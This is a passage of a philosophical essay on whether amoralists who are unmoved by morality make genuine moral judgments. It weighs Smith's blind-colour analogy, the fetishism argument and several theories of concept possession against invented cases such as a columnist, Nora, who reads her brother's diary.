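Hare's account has a testable consequence. If someone uses "wrong" only to report common opinion, then "Is it wrong?" and "Would people say it is wrong?" are the same question to him. He should give the same answer to both, and if he does not know what people think about a new question, he should be unable to answer either. When asked for his reasons, he should cite common opinion. Someone who makes his own judgments can answer yes to one question and no to the other.

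Suppose we ask a speaker whether an act is wrong and whether most people think it is. Matching answers would prove little. Nearly everyone would answer yes to both questions about murder, and even on disputed questions a conformist may sincerely agree with his neighbors about everything. It would be more revealing to tell the speaker that a new survey shows most people disagree with him. If he believes the survey and has only been reporting their opinion, he should change both answers. If he has been making his own judgment, he needs to change only his answer about other people.

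Some studies of psychopathic offenders ask both what the offender thinks is wrong and what he thinks most people would say is wrong. An offender who sincerely answers the two questions differently isn't using "wrong" just to report what he thinks most people believe. A defender who thinks that amoralists report an expert standard would allow for such differences, but would expect an amoralist's view of what is wrong to always match what he thinks the best interpreters of most people's morality would say. Hare wouldn't treat the answers as decisive, since he expects someone who wholeheartedly accepts a moral rule "to live, not merely talk, differently" from someone who doesn't (Hare 1963).

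## Smith's comparison of the amoralist with a blind user of color words

Michael Smith denied that people like Tom make moral judgments, but unlike Hare, he did not claim that they only report other people's opinions. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he compared the amoralist with a woman who has been blind from birth but has some other reliable way to tell what color things are. She could correct a sighted friend about the color of a shirt, but many philosophers would deny that she has fully mastered the word "red".

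### The practicality requirement

Smith's version of internalism, which he calls the practicality requirement, holds that if someone judges that it is right for her to do something in certain circumstances, either she is motivated to do it in those circumstances or she is practically irrational. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, lists the kinds of irrationality Smith means, which include weakness of will, depression, apathy, addiction and compulsion. A depressed woman can therefore judge that she ought to help her neighbor and feel no motivation to do it. But Patrick isn't depressed or weak-willed, so unless he is irrational in some other way, Smith has to say that Patrick makes no moral judgment.

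Conditional internalism needs "irrational" to mean more than "unmoved by one's moral judgments". Otherwise, the requirement would be that people are moved by their moral judgments unless they aren't, which externalists can accept. Björklund and colleagues cite several critics who worry that conditional internalism is empty in this way.

Smith avoids the problem by analyzing rightness in terms of what one would want if one were fully rational. In his sense, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly, and has a coherent and unified set of desires. Suppose Ruth and Clara each believe that they would want to give blood if they were fully rational, but only Ruth wants to. Clara lacks a desire that she believes she would have if she were fully rational, so Smith concludes that her attitudes fit together less well than Ruth's and that this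 is a failure of rationality. Ruth's attitudes fit together better even if her belief is false.

The depressed woman is in Clara's position, and so is any amoralist who believes that he would want to help if he were fully rational, however calm and clever he seems. An amoralist who isn't incoherent in this way must lack that belief, so on Smith's analysis he doesn't judge that he ought to help. Wallace prefers to read Patrick as thinking that his duty gives him no reason to help, but Smith would answer that Patrick doesn't really think he has a duty.

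Brink rejects this account of what is rational. In his 1997 reply, as Shankar summarizes it in *Moral Motivation and the Externalist Challenge*, he argues that rational action advances the agent's own interests, and that impartial moral demands sometimes don't. If Brink is right, someone can judge that he ought to repay a loan and rationally not care. Bromwich, by contrast, defends internalism without exceptions. She thinks that once Smith allows people to judge sincerely without being moved, his view is hard to distinguish from externalism. But Smith and externalists still disagree about whether a rational person could judge that he ought to help and be indifferent.

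Strandberg thinks Smith can't drop his analysis of rightness and just say, as Tresan does, that we don't *call* a belief a moral judgment unless motivation goes with it. If this were only a matter of labels, it would be odd to withhold the label from the beliefs of unmoved people who are rational but not from those of unmoved people who are depressed. He thinks something in the content of the judgment has to explain the difference. So the practicality requirement is only as secure as Smith's analysis of rightness.

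### From reliable use to mastery

Externalists usually support their examples by pointing out how well the amoralist uses moral words. Smith's comparison, on pages 68 to 71 of his book, challenges the step from using words well to mastering them. Imagine that a machine lets the blind woman feel on her skin how surfaces reflect light. She calls tomatoes red and lawns green, as sighted people do, and the same properties of tomatoes and lawns explain why. The argument can be set out like this:

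1. The blind woman applies color words as reliably as sighted people do, in response to the same properties of things.
2. Philosophers who know this still disagree about whether she has mastered color words. Many think that mastery partly consists in being able to have the right visual experiences under suitable conditions.
3. If people can agree about how reliably she uses the words and still reasonably disagree about her mastery, then reliable use doesn't settle the question of mastery.
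4. So an amoralist's reliable use of moral words doesn't settle whether he has mastered them.

The comparison shows only that externalists can't take for granted that reliable use is enough for mastery. It may still be enough, since the side that demands visual experience in the dispute about the blind woman may be wrong. But the comparison does work against the cases that defeated Hare. With her machine, the woman could name the color of a newly discovered beetle that nobody had seen in daylight, and could stick to her answer when a crowd disagreed. Her independence would show only that she has a good method, which nobody denies. Tom's independent views about the digital coin might likewise show only that he is good at telling what people owe each other.

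Bromwich thinks that someone can use any concept reliably without understanding it. She borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge about a man she names Albert. Albert picks out sofas as well as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if people sat on them. Bromwich says that he doesn't understand the concept of a sofa, because he denies what is essential to sofas. She admits that, unlike Albert on sofas, an amoralist may say nothing strange about morality.

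Albert is wrong about sofas, and he couldn't be wrong about them unless he could think about them. So a man can apparently make judgments using a concept that he has not mastered. Smith's claim that amoralists may lack mastery of moral words is therefore not enough to show that they "try to make moral judgements but fail". He also needs to show that mastering moral words requires being motivated under suitable conditions, that the amoralist is in those conditions, and that nobody can make a moral judgment without such mastery. Externalists deny that mastery requires motivation, and the example of the blind woman gives them no reason to change their minds, since her motives play no part in it.

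### What plays the part of seeing red

The blind woman has never seen red. The amoralist lacks motivation, but motivation doesn't have the role in moral judgment that seeing has in judgments about color. A sighted person normally judges that a tomato is red because she sees that it is, so her experience is her evidence. On Smith's account, motivation comes after the judgment. Someone believes that she would want to help if she were fully rational, and if she is rational, she then wants to help. She doesn't discover that helping is right by noticing that she wants to. If she did, she would have to doubt that it was right whenever she got tired and stopped wanting to help.

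Perhaps a better comparison for the amoralist is a man who sees colors normally but never feels their usual effects. Red warning lights don't alarm him, and he finds a gray steak as appetizing as a brown one. Yet nobody would say he doesn't know what "red" means. Jaffro (2015) makes a related objection to Smith in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* Perceiving a color is a response to an object's disposition to produce that perception, and Jaffro argues that our response to what seems morally desirable isn't a response in the same sense.

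Smith could reply that the comparison doesn't have to fit at every point, and in one respect it fits rather well. A sighted woman in a dark room can't see red, but she keeps her mastery of the word because she would see red if someone turned on the light. A depressed woman might similarly keep her mastery of "right" because she would be motivated if she recovered. Smith could add that some words might require a response that follows a judgment instead of one that leads to it, but he would then need a separate reason to think that moral words are like this.

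The blind woman and Tom also reach their answers in different ways. She needs a machine because she can't look, which is the ordinary method. Tom decided what he owed Lars by thinking about the loan, as anyone else would. If Tom's method is missing something, it is most likely feeling. Most people would feel uneasy at the thought of handing Lars ten cents, and that unease might be part of how they tell that it would be wrong.

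Neil Sinhababu builds a theory of moral judgment on this idea in *Humean Nature* (2017). As Dolcini explains in *Moral Beliefs and Cognitive Homogeneity* (2018), Sinhababu holds that nobody can master the concept of yellow without knowing what it is like to experience yellow, or the concept of wrongness without knowing what wrongness feels like. Guilt or horror typically causes us to judge that an act is wrong, so here the experience comes before the judgment, as it does with color. These feelings involve desires, which is why moral judgments usually motivate people.

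Sinhababu, an externalist, thinks people can also form moral beliefs through argument or testimony, and that these beliefs need not motivate them. He thinks psychopaths acquire their moral beliefs from people who have moral feelings, much as blind people learn from the sighted that grass is green. A blind person who has learned this surely believes something about grass. If moral feeling corresponds to color experience, then the comparison suggests that the amoralist has moral beliefs at second hand and doesn't fully grasp the concepts in them. That is quite different from saying that he tries to make moral judgments and fails.

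Dolcini objects that Sinhababu's view implies two kinds of moral belief, which can have the same content but differ in whether they motivate. She prefers to say that psychopaths have abnormal feelings but form moral concepts the same way everyone else does. If she is right, moral concepts don't require moral feeling, and the comparison with color fails.

### What people born blind know about color

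Psychologists have tested people who were born blind and found that they knew much more about color than a story told by John Locke suggests. In Locke's story, a studious blind man announced that he finally understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

*Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and color, among other tasks. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except color. This is surprising because sighted people found color the easiest feature to put into words, so one might expect blind people to have heard the most about it. The blind participants seem to have inferred much of what they knew from the kind of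 animal and where it lives, instead of remembering descriptions.

Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups reasoned about color similarly. They expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in color more often than two cars. They also made similar predictions about objects the researchers had invented, and gave similar explanations of why things have their colors.

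An earlier experiment found a difference between blind and sighted people that is harder to notice in conversation. Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2007), in *Effect of Congenital Blindness on the Semantic Representation of Some Everyday Concepts*, showed that color influenced how sighted people grouped fruits and vegetables when they had to pick the odd one out of three, but had no detectable influence on people born blind, even those who knew the items' colors.

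None of these people had a machine like the one in the thought experiment, and they were worse than the imaginary woman at saying what color things are, the one skill the thought experiment grants her. But they understood how color works, which makes it less plausible that someone who has never seen a color uses color words without understanding them. This gives externalists some encouragement, because if people can learn so much about color without seeing it, an amoralist might learn as much about wrongness without caring about it.

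The fruit experiment fits Smith's comparison better. The blind participants knew that certain things were red, but this knowledge didn't shape their thinking in the usual way. Similarly, an amoralist might know that a contract is unfair and never think of it as belonging with theft and fraud unless someone asked. But the researchers measured how people group things, and we can't tell from their results whether grouping by color is part of having color concepts or just something sighted people tend to do.

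### Whether externalism turns good people into fetishists

Since the color comparison leaves it open whether mastery of moral words requires motivation, Smith needs another argument for internalism. He gives one on pages 71 to 76. It concerns good people who change their minds, and Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, goes through it in detail. Suppose a good and strong-willed woman has always voted for the libertarian party. A friend convinces her that this is wrong and that she ought to vote for the social democrats. She then becomes motivated to vote for the social democrats. Smith argues as follows:

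1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her moral judgment, her motivation reliably changes with it.
2. Internalists can explain this, because a rational person is motivated to do what she judges right.
3. Externalists have to explain it by a desire that she already had. It can't have been her desire to vote for the libertarians, so it must have been a desire to do whatever is right.
4. Her desire to vote for the social democrats is then only a means to doing what is right, and so are all her other moral desires.
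5. But good people care directly about such things as honesty and the welfare of their friends. Caring about these things only because they are right is a fetish.
6. So externalists give a false picture of good people.

Philosophers call a desire to do whatever is right, under that description, a desire to do right *de dicto*. A desire to do some particular thing that is in fact right, such as keeping a promise, is a desire to do right *de re*. Smith supports premise 5 with the example of a man who has to choose between saving his wife and saving a stranger. The man wants to save his wife only because he believes that it is right and he wants to do what is right, whereas most wives would hope that their husbands acted out of love for them.

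Lillehammer points out that this man hasn't changed his mind about anything, so we learn little from him about people who have. Lillehammer asks us to consider someone who has always thought that morality demands little, and who becomes convinced that it requires him to give up everything he owns, perhaps even his life. If he does so out of a general desire to do what is right, nobody would call him a fetishist for not yet loving the sacrifice for its own sake.

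Lillehammer thinks that this general desire is also useful when nobody's values have changed. A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She doesn't care about her husband's feelings that evening, but she believes that an affair would be wrong, and her desire not to do wrong stops her from having one. A father learns that his son is a murderer and knows that the boy will be executed if he informs the police. He informs them because he judges that he ought to. It would be much more disturbing if he had wanted, for its own sake, to send his son to his death.

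Even where the general desire to do what is right would be a poor motive by itself, externalists can say that good people have other motives too. In his 1997 reply, Brink argued that this desire is compatible with caring directly about other people. Svavarsdóttir makes the desire to be moral central to her theory but doesn't think it is the only desire a good person needs. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* makes the similar point that an externalist's virtuous person can also care directly about justice. The man in Smith's example could both love his wife and want to do what is right, as most husbands presumably do.

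Smith can still ask where the convert's *new* desires come from. She didn't care about the social democrats before, and if she is a good person, her support for them should not remain just a way of doing her duty. Lillehammer answers that externalists never denied that a moral belief can directly cause a desire. They say only that it sometimes doesn't, and that this need not be irrational. Copp offered a similar answer, that good people may simply be disposed to want to do what they judge right, and concludes in *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997) that Smith's defense of the practicality requirement is unsuccessful. James Dreier suggested in 2000 that a good person may have a second-order desire (a desire about her own desires) to care directly about whatever is right. When she changes her mind about politics, this desire leads her to start caring about the new cause for its own sake,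 as a man who wants to love music might come to love it by taking up the piano.

These replies seem enough to me. Smith is right that it would be cold to care about one's wife only because it is right to do so, but externalists don't have to describe good people that way. Externalists can't explain why every rational person's motivation follows her judgment, but premise 1 is only about good and strong-willed people. Lillehammer notes that being moved by one's moral judgments may be part of what we mean by calling someone good and strong-willed.

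Lillehammer also turns Smith's charge of moral fetishism against Smith. Someone might come to believe that morality requires drowning all disabled people at birth. The practicality requirement implies that he is irrational if this belief doesn't move him. Lillehammer thinks that someone who is moved by his moral judgments no matter how terrible they are has a moral fetish too. Lillehammer proposes instead that failing to be moved is irrational only when one really has a reason to do what one judges right.

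### What Smith has withdrawn

By 1996, Smith had given up the claim that people always have a normative reason (a reason that would justify acting) to do what they judge rational. He still held that they rationally should do it, though Lillehammer says he doesn't understand the force of this "should". Smith's change helps a little with the man who believes in drowning babies. Smith can say that nothing justifies acting on such a belief, but that the man's attitudes still don't fit together if he isn't moved by it.

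Thirty years after the book, Smith made larger concessions. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still thinks that the conflict between objectivity, motivation and Hume's theory is the central problem in metaethics, and that some form of moral rationalism solves it. But in 1994 he assumed that he was describing the concepts ordinary people use, and he thought that philosophers who analyzed moral concepts differently were mistaken about their own concepts. He no longer thinks he has to accuse them of this error. "Perhaps folk moral thinking is more diverse than I imagined," he writes. He now argues that moral concepts, as he understands them, are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world, whether or not ordinary people already use them.

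This matters for amoralists, although Smith doesn't apply it to them. Perhaps when some people call an act wrong, they make no claim about what they would want if they were fully rational. Someone who uses "wrong" their way could judge robbery wrong, be fully rational and not care. Smith could still say that this person makes no moral judgment in Smith's sense, but not that the person is trying to make one and failing, because the person may be making exactly the judgment they intend.

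Smith also now calls one of the book's main arguments a failure. He had claimed that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, so that what is right doesn't depend on what anyone happens to want. He illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both reason superbly and make their beliefs and desires coherent, but one becomes a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who explains right and wrong in terms of principles that people could agree on. Smith can't say which of them started from better premises without already knowing what is desirable, which he had hoped to establish by showing that people like them would agree.

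The failure does more damage to the objectivity of morality than to the practicality requirement. Clara's attitudes fit together badly because she believes she would want to give blood if she were rational, and this is so whether or not anyone else would want the same.

Smith replaces the old argument with one that starts from what it is to be an agent. He thinks we can rank agents by how reliably they do what they have reason to do, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. He argues that the best possible agents would want everyone to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires in it, and would not want to interfere with anyone who was doing so. It follows that all agents capable of having reasons, including Patrick, have reasons to help people and to leave them alone, whatever those agents want. If this is right, Patrick's indifference is a defect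 in him as an agent. But he could have that defect and still fully understand what Virginia means when she says that he ought to help.

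## What possessing a moral concept requires

Suppose Nora writes a newspaper column that answers readers' moral questions. One reader asks whether it would be wrong to read his late sister's diary. Nora says it would, because his sister asked him to burn it. He replies that his sister later changed her mind and left him the diary in her will, so Nora corrects her answer. She often disagrees with her readers, and she handles new problems sensibly. But Nora's own late brother asked her to burn his diary, and she is reading it. She admits that this is wrong and has no inclination at all to stop.

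Nora uses the word "wrong" just as a competent speaker would, but she does not care whether actions are wrong. On Smith's comparison with a blind user of color words, one could still deny that she has mastered the word. Whether she has depends on what possessing a concept requires. Philosophers have developed several answers to that question, mostly without considering amoralists.

People can apparently make judgments with concepts they haven't mastered, so Nora might judge that reading the diary is wrong without fully understanding wrongness. An internalist who denies that she makes this judgment therefore has to show that motivation is needed to possess the concept, not just to master it.

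### Applying the concept to the right cases

The simplest answer is that someone possesses a concept if she can tell what it applies to. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, ties a person's grasp of a concept to her ability to apply it correctly. Someone who counts overstuffed armchairs as sofas has only a partial grasp of the concept of a sofa. A person who picks out sofas perfectly has a full grasp of it, even if she gives a mistaken account of what sofas are. On this view, Nora has the concept of wrongness regardless of her motives.

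However, two different concepts can apply to exactly the same things. Chrisman points out in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics* that someone might understand "trilateral" and not "triangular", although every closed figure with three angles has three sides. Sinclair (2017) gives a moral example in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*. "German Chancellor from 1933 to 1945" and "most evil individual of the 20th century" pick out the same man, but a historian could use the first description without having any moral thoughts. So Nora's perfect record doesn't show which concept she is using. She may be thinking about what a certain moral code forbids, which happens to be all and only wrong acts. To find out, we have to look at what else she does with the concept.

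### Drawing the right inferences

Christopher Peacocke thinks that each concept has possession conditions, which say what a thinker must be able to do to have thoughts involving it. These conditions usually include making certain inferences. In Sinclair's example, someone with no tendency to infer from "this is grass" that it is a plant wouldn't have the concept of grass, however well he could tell grass from other things.

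It is hard to say which inferences define "wrong". Chrisman, sketching Simon Blackburn's view, lists some plausible ones, such as inferring that an act is wrong because it causes unnecessary suffering, or that it isn't wrong because it is right. Nora makes inferences like these every week. If possessing the concept requires only inferences from belief to belief, she has it. But Chrisman's list also includes a step that Nora never takes, from believing that an act is wrong to intending not to do it.

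Ralph Wedgwood developed a practical theory of this kind in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), where he argues that moral terms get their meaning from their role in practical reasoning. His central rule links judgments about what is better to intentions. Suppose I accept that taking the train is, all things considered, a better thing for me to do than driving. This commits me to intending to take the train rather than drive, if I do either. "Commits" here means that if it is rational for me to accept that taking the train is better, it is rational for me to have the intention, at least if the question comes up. To possess the concept, I must be disposed to follow the rule, though I may sometimes fail to.

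Being committed to an action is different from tending to do it. Someone who has promised to come to dinner is committed to coming even if he has forgotten. Chrisman therefore distinguishes between the claim that moral thoughts commit people to acting and the claim that they tend to make people act. If only the first is true, Nora can have the concept and fail to act on her commitment. She has more trouble meeting Wedgwood's requirement of a disposition. A depressed woman may keep the disposition while her illness blocks it, but nothing seems to be blocking such a disposition in Nora.

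Even so, Wedgwood's rule doesn't obviously exclude Nora. She said that reading the diary was wrong, not that burning it would be better all things considered. She may think that morality forbids reading it but that reading it is still the best thing to do, much as Wallace suggests that Patrick sees no reason to do his duty. In that case she follows Wedgwood's rule. An internalist needs a similar rule for "wrong", and a reason to think that nobody can have the concept without being disposed to follow that rule.

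The general theory doesn't supply that reason. Sinclair says that a theory of this type can explain internalism, if it is true, by including links to motivation among the defining ones, and can leave them out if internalism is false. He rejects versions that include only beliefs because they can't explain why moral concepts are practical, but this is no argument against someone who doubts that moral concepts are practical in the relevant sense.

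A link to action isn't enough for possessing a moral concept either. A man could reliably do whatever he calls "better" but call things better at random. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, object that Wedgwood can't get from the action-guiding role of moral terms to a genuine property that they stand for. Sinclair agrees, and adds that competence with a concept that refers to something in the world should involve some sensitivity to that thing. He keeps the link to motivation and concludes that moral concepts don't refer to such properties. One could instead hold that they do refer to such properties and give up the link to motivation. Nora is sensitive to broken promises and betrayals and the man isn't, so she seems more likely to be someone who thinks about right and wrong.

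### Burge's arthritis and sofa cases

Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that people can have a concept they don't fully understand, because other speakers help to determine what they are thinking about. His best-known thought experiment has three steps:

1. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years. He also thinks that he has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh.
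2. Now imagine the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community the word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis. So although the man says the same things, he doesn't believe that he has *arthritis* in his thigh. Burge says, in a passage quoted by the MIT Open Learning Library, that he probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all.

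Nothing inside the man differs between the two communities, so the difference in his thoughts must come from outside him. Sawyer notes that this isn't a proof. Someone could insist that the man has the same private concept in both communities, but they would then have to reinterpret much of what people ordinarily say about each other's beliefs.

The first step matters most for Nora. The man misunderstands what arthritis is, yet he does believe that he has it in his thigh. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* recounts that when the doctor corrects him, he drops the belief and asks what else could be wrong. By deferring to the doctor instead of replying that he was using the word in his own sense, he treats the correction as being about the thing he was worried about.

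Deference differs from Hare's inverted-commas use. The man is talking about his thigh, not about what doctors would say about it. Similarly, Nora might rely on others to help fix what "wrong" means and still give her own opinion about the diary.

On Burge's account, the amoralist very probably has the concept of wrongness. She knows far more about wrongness than Burge's patient knows about arthritis, and she accepts correction. Even if fully understanding "wrong" required some motivation, she would only be like the patient, who has the concept without having mastered it. Deferring to experts is harder in morality than in medicine, because people disagree about who the moral experts are, if there are any. Deference also requires that someone else already has the concept, so it couldn't explain how a community in which nobody cared about morality came to have moral concepts.

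In Burge's second case, from 1986, Albert thinks that sofas are works of art or religious objects. His mistake doesn't rest on ignorance, because he knows that everyone else takes sofas to be furniture for sitting on and thinks that everyone else is wrong. He proposes reasonable tests, and would admit his mistake if we carried them out. Burge then imagines a physical duplicate of Albert in a place where the things that look like sofas, which Sawyer calls "safos", really are works of art or religious objects, and most would collapse under a person's weight. The duplicate has true beliefs about safos, while Albert has false beliefs about sofas. Sawyer takes this to show that the things people refer to help determine which concepts they have, whether or not anyone misunderstands a word.

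### Bromwich's argument from the sofa theorist

Bromwich uses Albert to attack the step from correct usage to understanding:

1. Albert applies "sofa" to the same things as everyone else.
2. Competent speakers agree that sofas are furniture for sitting on, and this shared account sets the standard for understanding the concept.
3. Albert rejects the account, so he doesn't understand the concept.
4. So someone can apply a concept correctly without understanding it.
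5. Externalists' evidence that amoralists understand "wrong" is that they apply it correctly.
6. So their evidence doesn't show that amoralists understand it.

Bromwich thinks this argument about sofas improves on Smith's comparison with colors. Colors may be special in requiring a particular response from the people who think about them, and sofas are not special in that way.

One might doubt premise 1, since Albert could refuse to call something a sofa after seeing a family sit on it all evening. Bromwich answers that Albert would treat that sofa as an exception, perhaps one that a mischievous artist built to take the weight.

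Premise 3 is much more doubtful. Burge says that Albert "need not lack linguistic understanding", and Sawyer, who quotes this, thinks it most plausible that he fully grasps the concept but has a false theory about sofas. That seems the better description, because Albert knows what other people mean and disagrees with them about the objects. Burge also allows that the account competent speakers agree on may be false, so doubting it can't by itself show that someone doesn't understand.

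Bromwich needs an example of someone who applies a concept correctly without understanding it, and neither of Burge's characters clearly fits this description. The arthritis patient misunderstands his concept, but he also misapplies it to his thigh, so he can't replace Albert in the argument.

Her conclusion in step 4 may still be true. A child could pick out triangles perfectly by counting their sides without knowing what an angle is, but she couldn't answer questions about their angles. Nora, by contrast, can explain her answers and correct her mistakes, so externalists have more evidence about her than premise 5 allows.

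Bromwich sees this difficulty and accepts that an amoralist may lack nothing except dispositions to act. She replies that internalists can explain why this lack matters by appealing to other theories they hold, such as the theory that moral judgments aren't beliefs or that some beliefs motivate by themselves. This avoids arguing in a circle, but it moves the dispute to theories that are just as controversial.

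Even if Nora doesn't fully understand "wrong", she might still judge that reading the diary is wrong, just as the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh without fully understanding "arthritis". Bromwich says that her demand for understanding concerns what externalists must show to convince us that an amoralist makes moral judgments, not a condition that anyone must meet to make one. So even if Bromwich's argument succeeds, it leaves Nora's understanding unproven, and internalists still need a separate argument that Nora makes no judgment.

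### Being connected to the property

Another answer starts from words like "water". People used the word long before they knew any chemistry, but on the causal theory it still referred to H₂O, because H₂O normally caused them to use it. Burge's view is broader. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, a thinker might have the concept of water through causal contact with it, communication with other people, or theorizing about it.

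Richard Boyd and David Brink explained moral words on the model of words for natural kinds, such as "water". Sayre-McCord's *'Good' On Twin Earth* (1997) defends a modified version, on which two people mean the same by a moral word if and only if the same *moral* kind regulates their use of it in the right way, which includes making them responsive to new information about that kind. Chemists can tell us which liquids are water, but he thinks moral theory has to tell us which acts belong together as wrong, and those acts might have little in common from a scientist's point of view.

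Nora passes this test. Betrayals and broken promises cause her to call acts wrong, and she changed her answer when she learned about the will. Sayre-McCord also requires that speakers use a moral word for a kind that is *normatively* significant. An internalist might object that wrongness has no significance for Nora, but this objection assumes internalism. If internalism is false, she can use the word for whatever matters morally without caring about it.

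Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's Moral Twin Earth story raises a well-known problem for causal theories. In Sinclair's version, a property that a consequentialist would pick out causes people on Earth to call acts "right", while a different property, to do with duties, causes people on a twin planet to do so. A simple causal theory implies that the two peoples are talking about different things, so if a visitor from the twin planet said that an act wasn't right and we said that it was, we could both be correct. But this seems to be a real disagreement.

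Sinclair concludes that the two peoples share the link between "right" and motivation. Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a related point in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*. Even if two communities' normative words apply to different acts, the communities may still disagree about whether to kill one person to save five, and that is the disagreement that matters in practice. Sayre-McCord can reply to the original story that acts of very different natural kinds might still belong to one moral kind, in which case the two peoples mean the same thing by "right".

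Nora's case suggests a different reply. Suppose a rival columnist says that reading the diary would have been fine even without the will, because nobody can harm the dead. Nora says it would have been wrong. They seem to disagree, although Nora has no attitude for or against reading diaries. If moral disagreement required opposed motives, they would not really be disagreeing. Perhaps they disagree simply because both use "wrong" to weigh the same sorts of considerations and answer the same questions.

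### Seeing the point from inside

John McDowell's 1981 argument concerns what philosophers call thick concepts, such as courage and cruelty, which seem to describe and evaluate at the same time. Some non-cognitivists think that each of these concepts divides into a description and an attitude. Allan Gibbard imagines a tribe, the Kumi, who call an act "gopa" if someone kills an outsider in the face of danger, and who then glory in it. A horrified visitor could easily learn which acts are gopa. McDowell thinks that courage is different. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, explains his argument, which comes to this:

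1. If courage divides into a description and an attitude, the description by itself settles which acts are courageous.
2. An outsider could then learn to pick out courageous acts, including new ones, without even trying to understand why people admire them.
3. No outsider could do that.
4. So courage doesn't divide in this way.

Croom defends premise 3 with the example of a man who wants to read in peace in a room full of crying babies and slaps each one to make it stop. The man isn't courageous, even though he shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, which sounds like a fair description of courage. We could add that courageous acts mustn't be foolish or degrading, but then the description would contain evaluations. Jonathan Dancy similarly argues that someone who missed the evaluative point of a thick concept couldn't predict how local people would use it from descriptive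 similarities alone.

Suppose Nora applies "courageous" and "cruel" as well as she applies "wrong", and classifies new acts just as her readers would. Whether this refutes McDowell depends on how she does it. If she has found a description, however long, that covers the cases without drawing on anyone's values, premise 3 is false. But a good record so far wouldn't prove she has one, because the next case might not fit. She may instead classify acts by imagining how people who admire courage would react. Their concerns would then still determine where the concept applies, and she would be relying on them indirectly.

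A third possibility seems the most natural for someone who gives good reasons. Nora may understand why people admire courage and use that understanding to judge new cases, without admiring courage herself. She then isn't McDowell's outsider, because his outsider hasn't begun to make sense of the community's admiration.

So an amoralist could be a good predictor without being a counterexample to McDowell's argument. His argument requires an understanding of certain concerns, and people can understand concerns they don't share, as a biographer may understand a miser's. Croom makes the stronger claim that mastery requires sharing a perspective from which some acts deserve praise and others contempt. The baby-slapper example doesn't show this, because a person who admired nobody could still see that slapping babies isn't the sort of thing people admire in the brave. Extending McDowell's conclusion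 to "wrong" would also require a further argument, since "wrong" isn't a thick concept.

Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, offers a more demanding account, based on Iris Murdoch's comparison of moral judgment with perception. A man with a brain injury might see lines and colors on a canvas but be unable to see them as a picture. He could still work out that the canvas shows a bowl of fruit by using a very long rule book that matched positions on a grid to familiar objects. A small child similarly learns that an act is wrong if it makes the baby cry. Denham contrasts such rule-book verdicts with "basic" moral judgments, which come from responding directly to other people's needs, hopes and fears. These responses already move us, so basic judgments motivate by definition. If moral competence requires the ability to make them, as Denham suggests, it requires motivation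 too.

If Nora works from rules, or reasons her way to every answer, she may never make a basic judgment. But the man with the rule book still correctly believes that the canvas shows fruit. Denham's comparison makes it plausible that Nora is missing something important about wrongness, but less plausible that she has no beliefs about it.

### The verdicts compared

| What possession requires | Does Nora have the concept? | Premise that produces the verdict | Place of motivation |
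|---|---|---|---|
| Applying it to the right cases | Yes | Correct sorting is enough | Usual companion |
| Inferences between beliefs | Yes | No defining inference ends in an intention | Usual companion |
| Inferences ending in intention | No, if "wrong" has such a rule | Possession takes a disposition to form the intention | Part of the concept |
| Deference to a community | Yes, perhaps without mastery | People can think with concepts they half understand | At most part of mastery |
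| Causal connection to the property | Yes | What regulates her use fixes what she thinks about | Usual companion |
| Understanding the concept's point | Yes | People can understand concerns they don't share | Usual companion |
| Feeling its point | No | Only people who share the concern can see the point | Part of the concept |

Nora counts as lacking the concept "wrong" only on the two accounts that add a premise specifically about moral concepts. Neither the general idea that inferences define concepts nor the idea that some concepts have a purpose implies that possessing "wrong" requires motivation. An internalist can add that premise, but needs an argument for it that doesn't rest on how concepts like "sofa" or "grass" work.

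The two accounts that exclude Nora also disagree about how motivation relates to moral judgment. On the practical version of the inference theory, motivation follows the judgment, while on Denham's account it belongs to the responses the judgment comes from. A man might feel nothing for other people but keep to a fixed policy of not doing whatever he works out to be wrong. He could satisfy the first account, because he forms the right intentions, but he would fail Denham's in the same way as Nora.

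## Amoralists with a moral past or a moral community

We know nothing about Nora's past. Suppose she was kind and scrupulous until her fifties, started her column to help people, and then slowly stopped caring about right and wrong. It seems natural to say that she still thinks reading the diary is wrong, because she has lost her motivation without changing her mind. Now suppose she has never cared. It is harder to believe that this Nora thinks reading the diary is wrong.

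Björklund and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to introduce *deferred internalism*. On this view, necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, either she has some motivation to do it or some suitably connected moral judgments, her own or other people's, come with motivation. So deferred internalism, unlike simple internalism, is compatible with the woman who keeps her promises but has no inclination at all to pay her taxes.

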